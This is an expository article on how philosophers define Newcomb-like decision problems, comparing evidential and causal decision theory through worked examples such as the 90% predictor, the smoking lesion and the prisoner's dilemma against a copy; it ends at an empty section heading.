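# Formal criteria for Newcomb-like decision problems

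## Newcomb's problem and the dispute over its definition

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose given what it believes and wants. Someone has to make a choice after a reliable predictor has acted on a forecast of that choice. The choice is then evidence about something the person can no longer influence. The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Philosophers have since extended the name to many other decisions, including whether to smoke, vote or betray an accomplice. They disagree about what makes a decision "Newcomb-like", and a case that meets one writer's definition often fails to meet another's.

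### The two boxes

Nozick restated the problem in 1974 in a *Scientific American* column by Gardner, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. A being whose predictions the agent has every reason to trust sets out two boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the second box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). The being puts the million in the second box if it predicts one-boxing. It leaves that box empty if it predicts two-boxing or expects the agent to let a random event decide. The being predicts and fills the boxes before the agent chooses, and the agent knows all of this.

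In the 1969 essay both boxes are opaque. Later writers usually make the $1,000 box transparent, as Schmidtz and Wright do in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*. This makes the problem easier to describe without changing the choice.

| | Box full (one-boxing predicted) | Box empty (two-boxing predicted) |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

There is a plausible argument for each act. One-boxing looks better because the being will almost certainly have foreseen the agent's choice. An agent who takes only the opaque box will therefore almost certainly leave with $1 million, and one who takes both with $1,000. But by the time of the choice the million is either in the box or not, and in both columns of the table two-boxing pays $1,000 more. Decision theorists say that two-boxing dominates. A textbook chapter, *Evidential and Causal Decision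 Theory*, adds a friend who has seen inside the box and wants the agent to do well. Whatever the friend saw, they would advise taking both.

Nozick found that people split almost evenly, each half thinking the other silly. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to Scientific American with a solution, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured two; the rest proposed cheating or rejected the set-up. Professional philosophers lean towards two boxes. Spencer's *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a 2018 essay collection of the same name, cites a survey in which roughly 55% of respondents took a side, and about 60% of those were two-boxers.

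### Acts, states and two ways of weighing them

Decision theorists break a choice down into acts, states and outcomes. The acts are the agent's options. The states are the possible conditions of the world that affect the result, described so that exactly one holds. An act and a state together determine an outcome, to which the agent attaches a value. In Newcomb's problem, the states are the opaque box being full and its being empty, and the outcomes are the four sums in the table. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the agent values money in proportion to its amount.

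Since the agent does not know which state holds, it has to weigh the outcomes by probability, and it matters which probability it uses. Take a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing without study is more pleasant than passing after it, and the same goes for failing, so if the student gives "pass" and "fail" the same weights in both rows, studying never pays. The mistake is plain enough: study makes a pass more likely. The student in the textbook chapter is 90% confident of passing with study and 20% confident without it. These are conditional probabilities. The probability of a state *s* conditional on an act *a* is the probability that both hold, divided by the probability of the act:

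P(s | a) = P(s and a) / P(a)

Conditional probability reflects any connection between act and state, causal or not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. Heads on the first toss raises the probability of heads on the second, though the first toss has no influence on the second. The two main theories of rational choice treat such non-causal connections differently.

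Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the highest expected value conditional on its being done. It counts all such connections:

EDT value of a = Σ P(s | a) × V(a and s)

where V is the value of an outcome and the sum runs over the states. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act that the agent expects to bring about the best results. A state is causally independent of an act if it would be the same whichever act the agent chose, and for states of that kind CDT uses plain probabilities:

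CDT value of a = Σ P(s) × V(a and s)

The student cannot use this second formula with "pass" and "fail" as the states, because studying affects which of them comes true. The states would have to specify how the exam result depends on studying. The philosopher David Lewis called complete hypotheses of this kind dependency hypotheses. Statisticians draw the same contrast in another notation. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes E(U | A = a) for the average utility of the agents who in fact do *a*, and E(U(a)) for the average if an outside intervention made everyone do *a*. EDT maximises E(U | A = a), and CDT maximises E(U(a)).

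Applying the formulas to Newcomb's problem requires a number for the predictor's accuracy. Nozick wrote only of enormous confidence in the being, while Schmidtz and Wright put its accuracy at 90%. The predictor must be 90% accurate whichever act the agent chooses, not just 90% accurate overall. Suppose that nine people in ten take both boxes and that a predictor forecasts two-boxing for everybody. This predictor is right 90% of the time, yet every one-boxer finds an empty box. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, therefore assumes the same accuracy for one-boxers and two-boxers.

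At 90%, EDT gives:

- One-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Two-boxing: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

One-boxing wins by $799,000. For CDT, let *p* be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. The choice cannot alter the contents, so *p* is the same for both acts:

- One-boxing: p × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

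Two-boxing is better by $1,000 at any value of *p*, so the agent does not have to estimate *p*. The predictor's accuracy does not affect the CDT comparison, but the EDT ranking reverses once the accuracy is close enough to that of a coin toss.

Redescribing the states as "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong" does not avoid the CDT result, because the CDT formula covers only states that are causally independent of the act, and these are not. If the box is full, the agent makes the prediction right by taking one box and wrong by taking two. Under this description, two-boxing no longer dominates, since it pays $1,000 when the prediction is right, while one-boxing pays $1,000,000. With fixed weights of 0.9 and 0.1, one-boxing even scores higher on the plain formula.

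### One name, several problems

A Newcomb-like problem is a decision of the same kind as Newcomb's problem, but philosophers disagree about which decisions are of that kind. Gallow's *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed* reviews the same 2018 collection as Spencer and finds that its contributors use the name inconsistently. José Luis Bermúdez counts a decision as a Newcomb problem only if EDT and CDT disagree about it. James Joyce lists five conditions, the first of which is that a brain state goes with each possible act. Huw Price and Yang Liu argue that the agent should regard the choice as causing the earlier prediction. In that case a causal decision theorist also has reason to one-box, and the two theories agree. So the decision that Price and Liu call Newcomb's problem is not a Newcomb problem by Bermúdez's or Joyce's definition. Reuben Stern suggests that an agent who leans towards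 keeping the sure $1,000 should allow that the predictor may be unable to foresee the choice. An agent who allows this no longer satisfies Joyce's conditions.

Gallow attributes this to the contributors' different questions. Joyce asks which theory of rational choice is correct, and needs cases in which the agent cannot influence the past. Price and Liu ask whether facts about causation rest on facts about rational choice, so a definition that excluded backward causation would beg the question. Stern asks whether forming an intention can make an act unpredictable. Each usage suits its purpose, but a result about "Newcomb's problem" in one essay may not apply to the decision of that name in another.

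Writers also differ on the predictor's accuracy. In Gallow's version, the predictor is right 60% of the time. Nozick, whom Neal quotes, presumed that everyone would take both boxes at 60%, and thought it crucial that the predictor be almost certain to be right. Neal thinks Nozick was mistaken about how people would choose at 60%, and reports no consensus on how accurate the predictor must be. Neal lists thirteen conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem, including conditions on what the participants know about the set-up and whether they care about future rounds.

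Other definitions are much shorter. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the essential feature is a correlation between a worse act and a good state that the act does nothing to bring about. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) requires only that an action be evidence about the world beyond its causal effect; the action need not be worse. In Sjölander's model of the problem, the prediction depends on the agent's decision theory and on traits such as age and education, and the act itself has no causal link to it.

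### What a definition is for

Philosophers argue about Newcomb's problem by comparing it with other cases, and they need a definition to know which comparisons are fair. Nozick compared it with the case of a person whose father is one of two men, one of whom died young of an inherited disease. The gene for the disease also brings a tendency towards scholarly life. The person would rather be an academic than a professional baseball player, but choosing the academic career would be evidence of having the gene. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason, since the father's identity was settled decades ago. If this case is of the same kind as Newcomb's problem, it supports two-boxing.

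Nozick did not think the comparison settled the matter. Whatever makes one case clear and another difficult may also affect which choice is right, so anyone who offers a parallel must explain why the difficult case is less clear. That explanation first requires a definition that specifies which features the two cases must share.

It also rules out some cases. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019) in which a philosophy student on a game show takes both boxes and goes home with $1,000, which seems to count against two-boxers in general. Neal replies that she does not face a Newcomb problem. The oracle asked her only whether she was a philosophy graduate student, and she knows that such students overwhelmingly take both boxes. She can therefore work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses. Advocates of EDT would then take both boxes too, so the story does not test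 one theory against the other.

How common Newcomb-like problems are also depends on the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls realistic versions plentiful. Arif Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, wrote that no real person has ever faced the version with a 90% predictor or ever will. Gallow gives the example of voters who take their own turnout as a sign that like-minded people are voting too. Bermúdez accepts that people face this choice but denies that it is a Newcomb problem, arguing that EDT and CDT will agree once the voter has taken in the readily available information. This dispute is partly about what "Newcomb problem" means and partly about how much a well-informed voter could still learn from the decision to vote.

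### Five test cases

The five decisions below differ in the features that the rival definitions pick out.

1. The 90% predictor. This is Newcomb's problem with the sums given above and a predictor that is right 90% of the time whichever act the agent chooses. The agent knows the accuracy and has no other clue to the prediction.

2. The 50.02% predictor. The boxes, the sums and the order of events are the same, but the predictor is right only 50.02% of the time, again whichever act the agent chooses. The probability that the opaque box is full is 0.5002 given one-boxing and 0.4998 given two-boxing. Over 10,000 rounds such a predictor would average two more correct forecasts than a fair coin.

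3. The smoking lesion. A genetic lesion makes people more likely to smoke and also more likely to get cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. The agent enjoys smoking but cares far more about avoiding cancer. In the textbook chapter's figures for a gene of this kind, the probability of cancer is 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given not smoking.

4. The prisoner's dilemma against a copy. Two prisoners in separate cells each decide whether to confess: if both confess they serve five years each, if both stay silent one year each, and if only one confesses that one goes free and the other serves eight. The agent cares only about its own sentence. The other prisoner is its exact copy, like the opponent with identical source code in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*.

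5. Death in Damascus. A man knows that Death has an appointment with him tomorrow, and he can spend the day in Damascus or in Aleppo. Death's appointment book, drawn up weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions, names one city, and the man dies if and only if he is there. In Allan Gibbard and William Harper's 1978 text, which mroman42 reproduces in *Death in Damascus*, the man would take his being in either city as strong evidence that the appointment is in that city.

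## Definition by evidence without causal influence

On the broadest definition, a decision is Newcomb-like if the act is evidence about something it does not cause. This definition does not require a predictor, a paradox, or a disagreement between EDT and CDT. Lewis (1979) comes close to it in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* by removing every feature of Newcomb's problem that makes no difference to the choice.

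### From a predictor to a fellow prisoner

Lewis describes the agent's situation in three conditions:

1. The agent can take a thousand dollars or leave it.
2. The agent may also get a million, but nothing the agent does now has any effect on whether it comes.
3. The million comes if and only if there is a prediction that the agent will leave the thousand.

Leaving the thousand corresponds to one-boxing, and taking it to two-boxing. Lewis keeps the first two conditions as they are and loosens the third.

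Lewis first argues that the prediction need not come before the choice. An early prediction makes the story more dramatic, but it matters only because it secures the second condition, that the choice cannot affect what went into the box. A prediction made during or after the choice would do just as well, provided the choice had no effect on it. Lewis adds that "predict" does not always mean "foretell", since we credit new theories with predicting phenomena that observers had already recorded.

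Lewis next drops the predictor. A computer could run some process and send a pulse of current to a machine that deposits the million, without anyone forming a belief about what the agent will do. Or people could fill the box according to the result without regarding it as a prediction. The agent faces the same decision either way. The third condition needs only what Lewis calls a "potentially predictive process". The agent gets the million if and only if this process has an outcome that could warrant a prediction that the agent will leave the thousand.

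Lewis's main example of such a process is simulation. Someone makes a replica of the agent, puts it in a replica of the agent's predicament, and sees whether it takes its thousand. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a scale model, a pattern of bits in a computer or an arrangement of beads on an abacus. Even a replica that resembles the agent poorly may have some predictive power. Lewis points out that, with the usual sums, the two conceptions of rationality conflict once the agent thinks the process is more than 50.05% reliable, which is only slightly better than chance.

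The easiest replica to find is another person in the same position. If that person's choice determines the payout, the agent gets the million if and only if the other person leaves their thousand. In the two-way version, two people sit in separate rooms, and each can take a thousand dollars and gets a million if the other declines. If both decline, each gets $1,000,000, and if both take, each gets $1,000. If only one takes, that person gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. These are the four payoffs of Newcomb's problem, and they also form a prisoner's dilemma in which taking the thousand corresponds to confessing. Lewis concludes that a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner.

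Lewis wanted this result because some philosophers refused to draw lessons from Newcomb's problem, which they considered too far-fetched, while he thought prisoner's dilemmas were "deplorably common". He would take the thousand in both problems because taking it is the dominant option, no matter how reliable the predictive process or how similar the partner.

### The condition in symbols

Lewis's second condition relies on the idea of causal independence. Gibbard and Harper defined it in 1978 with counterfactuals, which are statements about what would happen if something were the case. Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, quotes their definition. Write A □→ S for "if the agent were to do A, S would hold". A state S is causally independent of the choice between A and B if and only if

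(A □→ S) ↔ (B □→ S)

In words, S would hold under both acts or under neither. A first formal version of the broad definition then says that a decision is Newcomb-like if there are a state S and available acts A and B such that:

- S is causally independent of the choice between A and B, and
- P(S | A) ≠ P(S | B).

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) approaches the second clause from the other direction. If the agent is more likely to do A in some hidden states than in others, then A is informative about which state holds, whether or not there is a causal connection. Bayes' theorem makes the two descriptions equivalent:

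P(S | A) / P(S) = P(A | S) / P(A)

So it is enough that the agent's behaviour varies with a state that the agent cannot affect.

The first clause is harder to pin down because it depends on how one reads the counterfactuals. Dorst supposes that the predictor is right in the actual situation and in every situation much like it. The opaque box is then full in the nearest situation where the agent takes one box and empty in the nearest where the agent takes both, so the two counterfactuals about the million have different truth values. By Gibbard and Harper's definition, the contents of the box are therefore not causally independent of the choice, and Newcomb's problem itself fails the test. Their version of CDT also recommends one-boxing instead of two-boxing. With desirabilities of 0, 10, 100 and 101 for the four sums, one-boxing scores 100 and two-boxing 10.

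Dorst faults the definition rather than concluding that the choice fills the box, and he supports this with a case that involves no predictor. Someone will either go to the zoo today or never go. If they were to go, it would have been true a year ago that they were one year away from a zoo visit; otherwise, it would have been false. That fact about last year depends counterfactually on today's choice, but today's choice does not cause it.

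One remedy is to stipulate how the counterfactuals are read. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, describes how the philosopher Brian Skyrms did this, using counterfactuals that hold fixed everything except the choice and what it causally influences. On that reading, the box would have its actual contents whichever act the agent chose, so Newcomb's problem again meets the definition. The stipulation presupposes causation and so cannot explain what causation is, but it can still be used to classify decisions whose causal structure is specified in the problem.

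Chance creates another difficulty. Gallow imagines an agent who can pay $100 for a $1 bet that a coin will land heads. There may be no fact about how the coin would land if the agent took the bet. In that case, "the agent would win" and "the agent would lose" are both false, so an expected value that weights outcomes by the probabilities of such counterfactuals is zero, and this terrible bet is rated no worse than declining it.

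Lewis's dependency hypotheses avoid this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the term, a dependency hypothesis spells out in full which of the things that matter to the agent depend causally on the present choice, and how. Gallow reads Lewis as building each one, K, out of counterfactuals about chances. For every available act, K gives the chances of the possible results if the agent were to choose that act. In Newcomb's problem there are two dependency hypotheses:

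- K-full: one-boxing would bring $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000.
- K-empty: one-boxing would bring $0 and two-boxing $1,000.

The agent does not know which is true and cannot influence which is true. With these hypotheses as the states, the formulas for the two theories become:

CDT value of a = Σ P(K) × V(a and K)

EDT value of a = Σ P(K | a) × V(a and K)

The two formulas differ only in P(K) and P(K | a). That gives the broad definition its most useful form: a decision is Newcomb-like if, for some available act *a* and some dependency hypothesis K,

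P(K | a) ≠ P(K)

Suppose an agent facing the 90% predictor thinks one-boxing and two-boxing are equally likely. Then P(K-full) is 0.5 and P(K-full | one-boxing) is 0.9, so the decision passes the test. It would also pass with an uneven split, as long as both acts had some probability, because P(K) is an average of the conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each act is. In general, a decision passes whenever two acts with nonzero probability give K different conditional probabilities.

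The student deciding whether to study shows why the test uses dependency hypotheses instead of outcomes. Studying raises the probability of a pass from 20% to 90%, so it is strong evidence of passing. Suppose the student assigns probability 0.2 to "I would pass either way", 0.7 to "I would pass only if I studied" and 0.1 to "I would fail either way", and that these probabilities are the same conditional on studying as on not studying. They yield the 90% and the 20%. Studying is then evidence of passing only because of what it would cause, so the decision is not Newcomb-like. It becomes Newcomb-like if the student also regards the decision to study as a sign of talent, because "I would pass either way" is then more probable given studying.

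If no act is evidence about any dependency hypothesis, the two formulas are identical and EDT and CDT agree. Every disagreement between them therefore occurs in a decision that meets the condition. But EDT and CDT can also agree in a decision that meets the condition, because the same act can rank highest under different weights.

### Two looser wordings

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* defines a Newcomb-like problem as one in which an action gives evidence about the world beyond the action's causal effect. Taken literally, this includes evidence about things that are irrelevant to the decision. For example, ordering tea may be evidence that a person grew up in a tea-drinking family, which has no bearing on whether they will enjoy the tea. The dependency-hypothesis version excludes such evidence because a dependency hypothesis concerns only what the agent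 cares about.

*Newcomblike decision problems*, an entry on the reference website Arbital, similarly requires the choice to correlate with the outcome by some pathway other than the act's direct physical consequences. The entry gives three examples: someone may be predicting the agent, the agent may be dealing with someone very similar, or people with different genes may behave differently. The third example brings in medical cases that involve nothing like a prediction, such as the toxoplasmosis dilemma, in which a parasite may make people enjoy petting cats. The kitten in front of the agent is healthy, but wanting to pet it is a sign that the agent already has the parasite.

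Arbital also says that Newcomb-like problems force splits between decision theories that would agree on more normal problems. This is a further condition, because a correlation too weak to change anyone's choice satisfies the entry's first sentence but produces no split.

The two texts also differ on a variant in which both boxes are transparent, which Arbital lists among the Newcomb-like problems. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* points out that an agent who can see into the second box learns nothing about its contents from the choice, and that EDT and CDT both take the two boxes. If P(K | a) includes what the agent has already seen, this variant fails the evidential test.

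### The dispute over the prisoner's dilemma

Lewis states his conclusion about prisoner's dilemmas without restriction, but Sobel, in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, maintains that only some of them are pairs of Newcomb problems. His 1985 argument uses prisoners who are nearly certain to act alike, but for unconnected reasons. Suppose a prisoner is 98% sure of confessing and 99% sure that the other will confess, and treats the two choices as independent. The probability that they act alike is then about 97%. But the other's probability of staying silent is 1% whatever this prisoner does, so this prisoner's choice is no evidence of what the other will do.

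Lewis can accept Sobel's example. The other prisoner is a good replica because the two reason alike, and acts can be likely to match for other reasons. Lewis's measure of a predictive process, average estimated reliability, already reflects this difference because it averages the probability of a correct prediction over the two acts. In Sobel's example, that probability is 0.99 given confession and 0.01 given silence, so the average is 0.5, the same as for a coin toss. The example does show that knowing two prisoners will probably act alike is not enough to make their dilemma Newcomb-like in the evidential sense.

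Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, disputes the claim about real life. Common dilemmas recur many times, often with the same partner, as when two countries decide whether to put up trade barriers or two competing manufacturers set their prices. Woodward argues that if a Newcomb problem is repeated indefinitely and the predictor is slightly better than chance, an agent does better by always leaving the thousand than by always taking it. Lewis's advice to take it would then be wrong for the common cases.

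But Lewis's conditions describe a single choice. If taking the thousand today leads the partner to retaliate tomorrow, tomorrow's million is not causally independent of today's act, and the second condition fails for the series as a whole. *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners’ Dilemmas* (Schmidt-Petri 2005) accepts Lewis's identification of the Prisoners' Dilemma with Newcomb's problem, and recommends taking both boxes in a one-shot game but one box if the game repeats indefinitely. Woodward's point therefore weakens Lewis's remark about how common these problems are more than it weakens the identification.

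Woodward also notes that both prisoners rank the outcomes by self-interest, while the predictor has no obvious stake. At most, one can infer that the predictor would prefer the agent to get something, but not everything. Lewis can easily reply that his conditions do not mention a predictor, let alone one with preferences. The predictor's preferences do matter to the converse claim, that Newcomb's problem is a prisoner's dilemma between agent and predictor. Sobel accepts this claim only for versions in which both prefer a correctly predicted one-boxing to a correctly predicted two-boxing.

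Bermúdez argued in 2013 that no prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem. On his account, one could be only if the prisoners knew that they were similar enough to simulate each other. They would then have to treat the two outcomes in which they act differently as practically impossible. A prisoner's dilemma requires all four outcomes to be live possibilities, so prisoners with this knowledge would not be in one.

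The first step of Bermúdez's argument requires more than Lewis does. Lewis's third condition requires only that some potentially predictive process, even a poor one, determine whether the agent gets the million. If each prisoner is 60% confident of a match whichever act they choose, the mixed outcomes still have a probability of 40%, and the choice is still evidence of what the other prisoner does. Near-certainty does not separate the two problems either. An agent facing a nearly perfect predictor has just as much reason to dismiss the $0 and $1,001,000 outcomes, and few people would say that the agent therefore isn't facing Newcomb's problem. *There are replicas and replicas* (Céspedes 2013) also rejects Bermúdez's argument and sides with Lewis.

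In later work Bermúdez drew on the distinction between parametric and strategic choice. In a parametric choice, only the agent's act varies, and the environment fixes everything else. In a strategic choice, what is rational for each player depends partly on what the others choose. Bermúdez classes Newcomb's problem as parametric, because the predictor does not really choose, and the prisoner's dilemma as strategic. One can reply that a predictor who wants to be right does have preferences over the outcomes. But Lewis hardly needs that reply, because he identifies the two problems only when "considered as puzzles about rationality". A game theorist may have good reason to keep them apart, but the evidential test uses only a prisoner's probabilities for the other prisoner's act, conditional on each of their own possible acts.

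### Does the definition admit too much?

The broad definition sets no minimum for how much P(K | a) must differ from P(K). If any difference is enough, many ordinary decisions are Newcomb-like, because choices often reveal facts about people that matter to them. For example, someone who skips a training session learns a little about their own discipline, which partly determines their future health. Most of these decisions pose no puzzle about what to do.

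In a footnote, Lewis considers cases that pose no puzzle. The other prisoner may be too unlike the agent to be a useful replica, both may tend to choose at random, or the thousand may be worth too much relative to the million. In such cases, he writes, "on any conception, it is rational to rat", that is, to take the thousand. He calls such a case a "non-problem" but says it might legitimately count as a version of Newcomb's problem because it satisfies his three conditions.

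The evidential test gives different results across these cases. Suppose the first box holds $1,000, the second holds either $1,200 or nothing, and the predictor is 60% accurate for both acts. One-boxing is evidence that the second box is full, so the decision passes the test. But EDT values one-boxing at $720 and two-boxing at $1,480, so it agrees with CDT. If two prisoners each choose by tossing a fair coin, neither choice is evidence about the other, so the decision fails the test, although Lewis would still call it a Newcomb problem. His conditions are more permissive here than the formal definition because a process can be "potentially predictive" without giving this agent any evidence.

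Whether this breadth is a fault depends on how the definition is used. A study of where EDT and CDT weight the possibilities differently needs to include cases in which their advice agrees, since the weights differ there too. But finding many decisions that are Newcomb-like in this sense does not show that the two theories often give different advice. Besides the three conditions, Lewis's own argument from everyday life requires the agent to consider the other prisoner reliable enough for the theories to disagree, and Lewis says only that this may well be so. In "Causal Decision Theory" (1981), Lewis uses "Newcomb problems" for a much narrower class, the cases in which the noncausal theory gives the wrong answer.

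### The five test cases

All five decisions meet the evidential definition, provided the agent takes the stated probabilities as its own. Fewer meet all three of Lewis's conditions.

| Test case | State the act does not cause | Probability of the state given each act | Evidential definition | Lewis's three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% predictor | Opaque box is full | 0.9 if one-boxing, 0.1 if two-boxing | Met | Met |
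| 50.02% predictor | Opaque box is full | 0.5002 if one-boxing, 0.4998 if two-boxing | Met | Met |
| Smoking lesion | Agent gets cancer | 0.8 if smoking, 0.2 if not | Met | Met only loosely |
| Dilemma against a copy | Copy stays silent | 1 if silent, 0 if confessing | Met | Met only loosely |
| Death in Damascus | Appointment is in Damascus | High if in Damascus, low if in Aleppo | Met | Not met |

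The 50.02% predictor meets the definition because the probability that it predicted one-boxing is 0.0004 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. Its accuracy is below Lewis's threshold, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes, and the case is a non-problem by his standard.

In the smoking lesion, the pleasure of smoking corresponds to the $1,000 and avoiding cancer to the $1,000,000. The lesion is potentially predictive in a weak sense, because it could warrant a prediction that the agent will smoke. But it only raises the probability of cancer, whereas Lewis's process determines whether the agent gets the million. The evidential verdict is also less secure than the table suggests. An agent who already knows how strongly it wants to smoke may learn nothing more about the lesion from smoking, in which case the desire screens off the lesion from the act.

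Against a copy, confessing saves one year if the copy stays silent and three if the copy confesses, whereas Lewis's thousand is worth the same in either case. This difference does not affect the evidence. Whether the case meets the definition depends more on the notion of causation. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* distinguishes a physical notion, on which changing the agent's policy leaves the copy's policy unchanged, from a logical one, on which it changes how their shared source code behaves everywhere. The case meets the definition on the physical notion. On the logical notion, the copy's act is an effect of the agent's policy, so the definition does not clearly apply.

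In Death in Damascus, neither city offers the man an advantage, like the thousand in Newcomb's problem, that he keeps wherever the appointment is, so Lewis's first condition fails. The case also lacks what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the essential feature of Newcomb's problem, an inferior act that is correlated with a good state. Whichever city the man chooses, his choice is evidence that he should have gone to the other one.

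## Definition by conflict between causal and evidential decision theory

Under a narrower definition, a decision is Newcomb-like only if EDT and CDT recommend different acts. This excludes decisions that meet the broad definition but where the evidence is too weak to change the choice. Bermúdez uses the term this way, and Neal notes that Arif Ahmed also considers a conflict between the two theories essential.

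In "Causal Decision Theory", Lewis uses "Newcomb problem" only for cases that EDT gets wrong, so his definition takes sides between the theories. He wrote that EDT commends "an irrational policy of managing the news" in these cases, since the agent picks an act because it would be good news about matters outside the agent's control. Anyone who thinks that EDT never goes wrong would have to conclude that there are no Newcomb problems in this sense. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) build in the opposite judgement by treating Newcomblike problems as a broad class in which CDT prescribes low-scoring actions although high scores are possible. One-boxers and two-boxers can both accept a neutral definition, which requires only that CDT and EDT recommend different acts.

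### Why require a conflict?

Only decisions in which EDT and CDT recommend different acts can test the two theories against each other. If they recommend the same act, the judgement that this act is right supports both equally.

The requirement also helps explain which details of Newcomb's story matter. Neal insists that the agent have ample time to think after the predictor fills the boxes. Thinking done earlier could influence the prediction, and CDT would have to take that influence into account. A high rate of correct predictions matters less. Neal mentions a variant by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in which the agent may one-box with any probability *p*, and a predictor who foresees *p* fills the opaque box with the same probability. EDT recommends *p* = 1 and CDT recommends *p* = 0, so the theories conflict even though the predictor's accuracy can be as low as one half.

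It is less clear that every case of conflict is a Newcomb problem. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, uses "Newcomb cases" for cases in which the option that gives the best evidence for a good result does not causally promote it. Kment separately treats some bets devised by Ahmed, on which EDT also disagrees with standard versions of CDT but seems to be right. A definition that makes conflict sufficient as well as necessary counts both groups as Newcomb problems.

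### Conditioning and intervening

The formal criterion compares E[U | a], which EDT maximises, with E[U | do(a)], which CDT maximises when formulated with the causal models of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

A causal model specifies how each variable depends on its direct causes. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the agent's disposition, *c*, influences both the act and the prediction, and that the prediction fixes the state *s*, whether the box is full or empty. Conditioning on the act treats it as a clue to the disposition:

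P(s | a) = Σ P(c | a) × P(s | c)

The do-operator works differently. As Sjölander explains, it deletes the equation that normally determines the act and puts the fixed value *a* into every other equation. The act then carries no information about the disposition, whose probabilities stay as they were:

P(s | do(a)) = Σ P(c) × P(s | c) = P(s)

One could estimate E[U | a] by watching similar agents choose. Estimating E[U | do(a)] would require randomly assigning acts to similar agents, as in the experiment in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. The assignments would have to come from outside the situation so that the predictor could not foresee them.

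A decision is then Newcomb-like if and only if no act is best by both measures:

argmax E[U | a] ∩ argmax E[U | do(a)] = ∅

Here argmax is the set of acts with the highest value. The two sets can differ but still overlap if one theory assigns equal value to acts that the other values differently. An agent can then satisfy both theories by taking an act in the overlap, so their advice does not conflict. A looser criterion would require only that the sets differ.

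*Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) compares the same two expectations. It gives a causal model of a Newcomb-like problem but does not define the term. In the model, one part of the environment's history (the causal past) may influence the action, and the action may influence another part (the causal future). The action can therefore be evidence about the past. The model does not require this evidence to be strong enough for EDT and CDT to disagree, so it fits both the broad and the narrow definitions.

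Oesterheld studies an artificial agent that maximises a score from an overseer, and the results imply that whether EDT and CDT conflict depends on what the agent values. Suppose the agent faces the 90% predictor and the overseer wants it to make money. If the overseer sees the payout and scores the agent by it, EDT and CDT disagree about which choice is better for the score, just as they do for the money. If the overseer instead sees only the choice and awards the expected payout conditional on it, one-boxing earns a score of 900,000 and two-boxing earns 101,000. Because the choice causes this score, both theories recommend one-boxing to an agent that cares only about its score. They still disagree about which choice is better for making money.

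### The gap between an act's two values

Let *s* range over states that are causally independent of the acts, and let u(a, s) be the utility of doing *a* in state *s*. EDT weights these utilities by P(s | a) and CDT by P(s). Subtracting an act's CDT value from its EDT value therefore gives the gap between them:

gap(a) = Σ [P(s | a) − P(s)] × u(a, s)

The gap is what EDT adds to an act's causal value because the act is good news, or takes away because it is bad news. Suppose that an agent facing the 90% predictor gives the opaque box a probability of 0.5 of being full. CDT then values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000. The gaps are:

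- One-boxing: (0.9 − 0.5) × $1,000,000 + (0.1 − 0.5) × $0 = $400,000
- Two-boxing: (0.1 − 0.5) × $1,001,000 + (0.9 − 0.5) × $1,000 = −$400,000

Adding them to the CDT values gives EDT's $900,000 and $101,000.

A conflict requires more than a gap. If CDT prefers *b* to *a*, EDT reverses the ranking only if

gap(a) − gap(b) > E[U | do(b)] − E[U | do(a)]

In other words, the advantage of *a* as news must exceed the causal advantage of *b*. With the 90% predictor, the first is $800,000 and the second is $1,000.

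The version with the 50.02% accurate predictor fails this test. The probability of a full box is only 0.0004 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. Under EDT, that difference is worth 0.0004 × $1,000,000 = $400, less than the $1,000 that two-boxing adds. The expected value is $500,800 for two-boxing and $500,200 for one-boxing, so EDT recommends two-boxing, as CDT does.

Even complete dependence may not produce a conflict. Oesterheld describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which one-boxing makes it certain that both boxes hold the same amount. Suppose, for example, that the predictor is perfect and puts $1,000 in the opaque box instead of the million. A one-boxer finds $1,000 there, while a two-boxer finds it empty and gets only the $1,000 in the other box. EDT is indifferent because the $1,000 that one-boxing indicates is in the opaque box equals the $1,000 that two-boxing adds.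 CDT still prefers two-boxing by $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore among the best acts on both theories, and the decision meets only the looser criterion.

### Dependence on the payoffs

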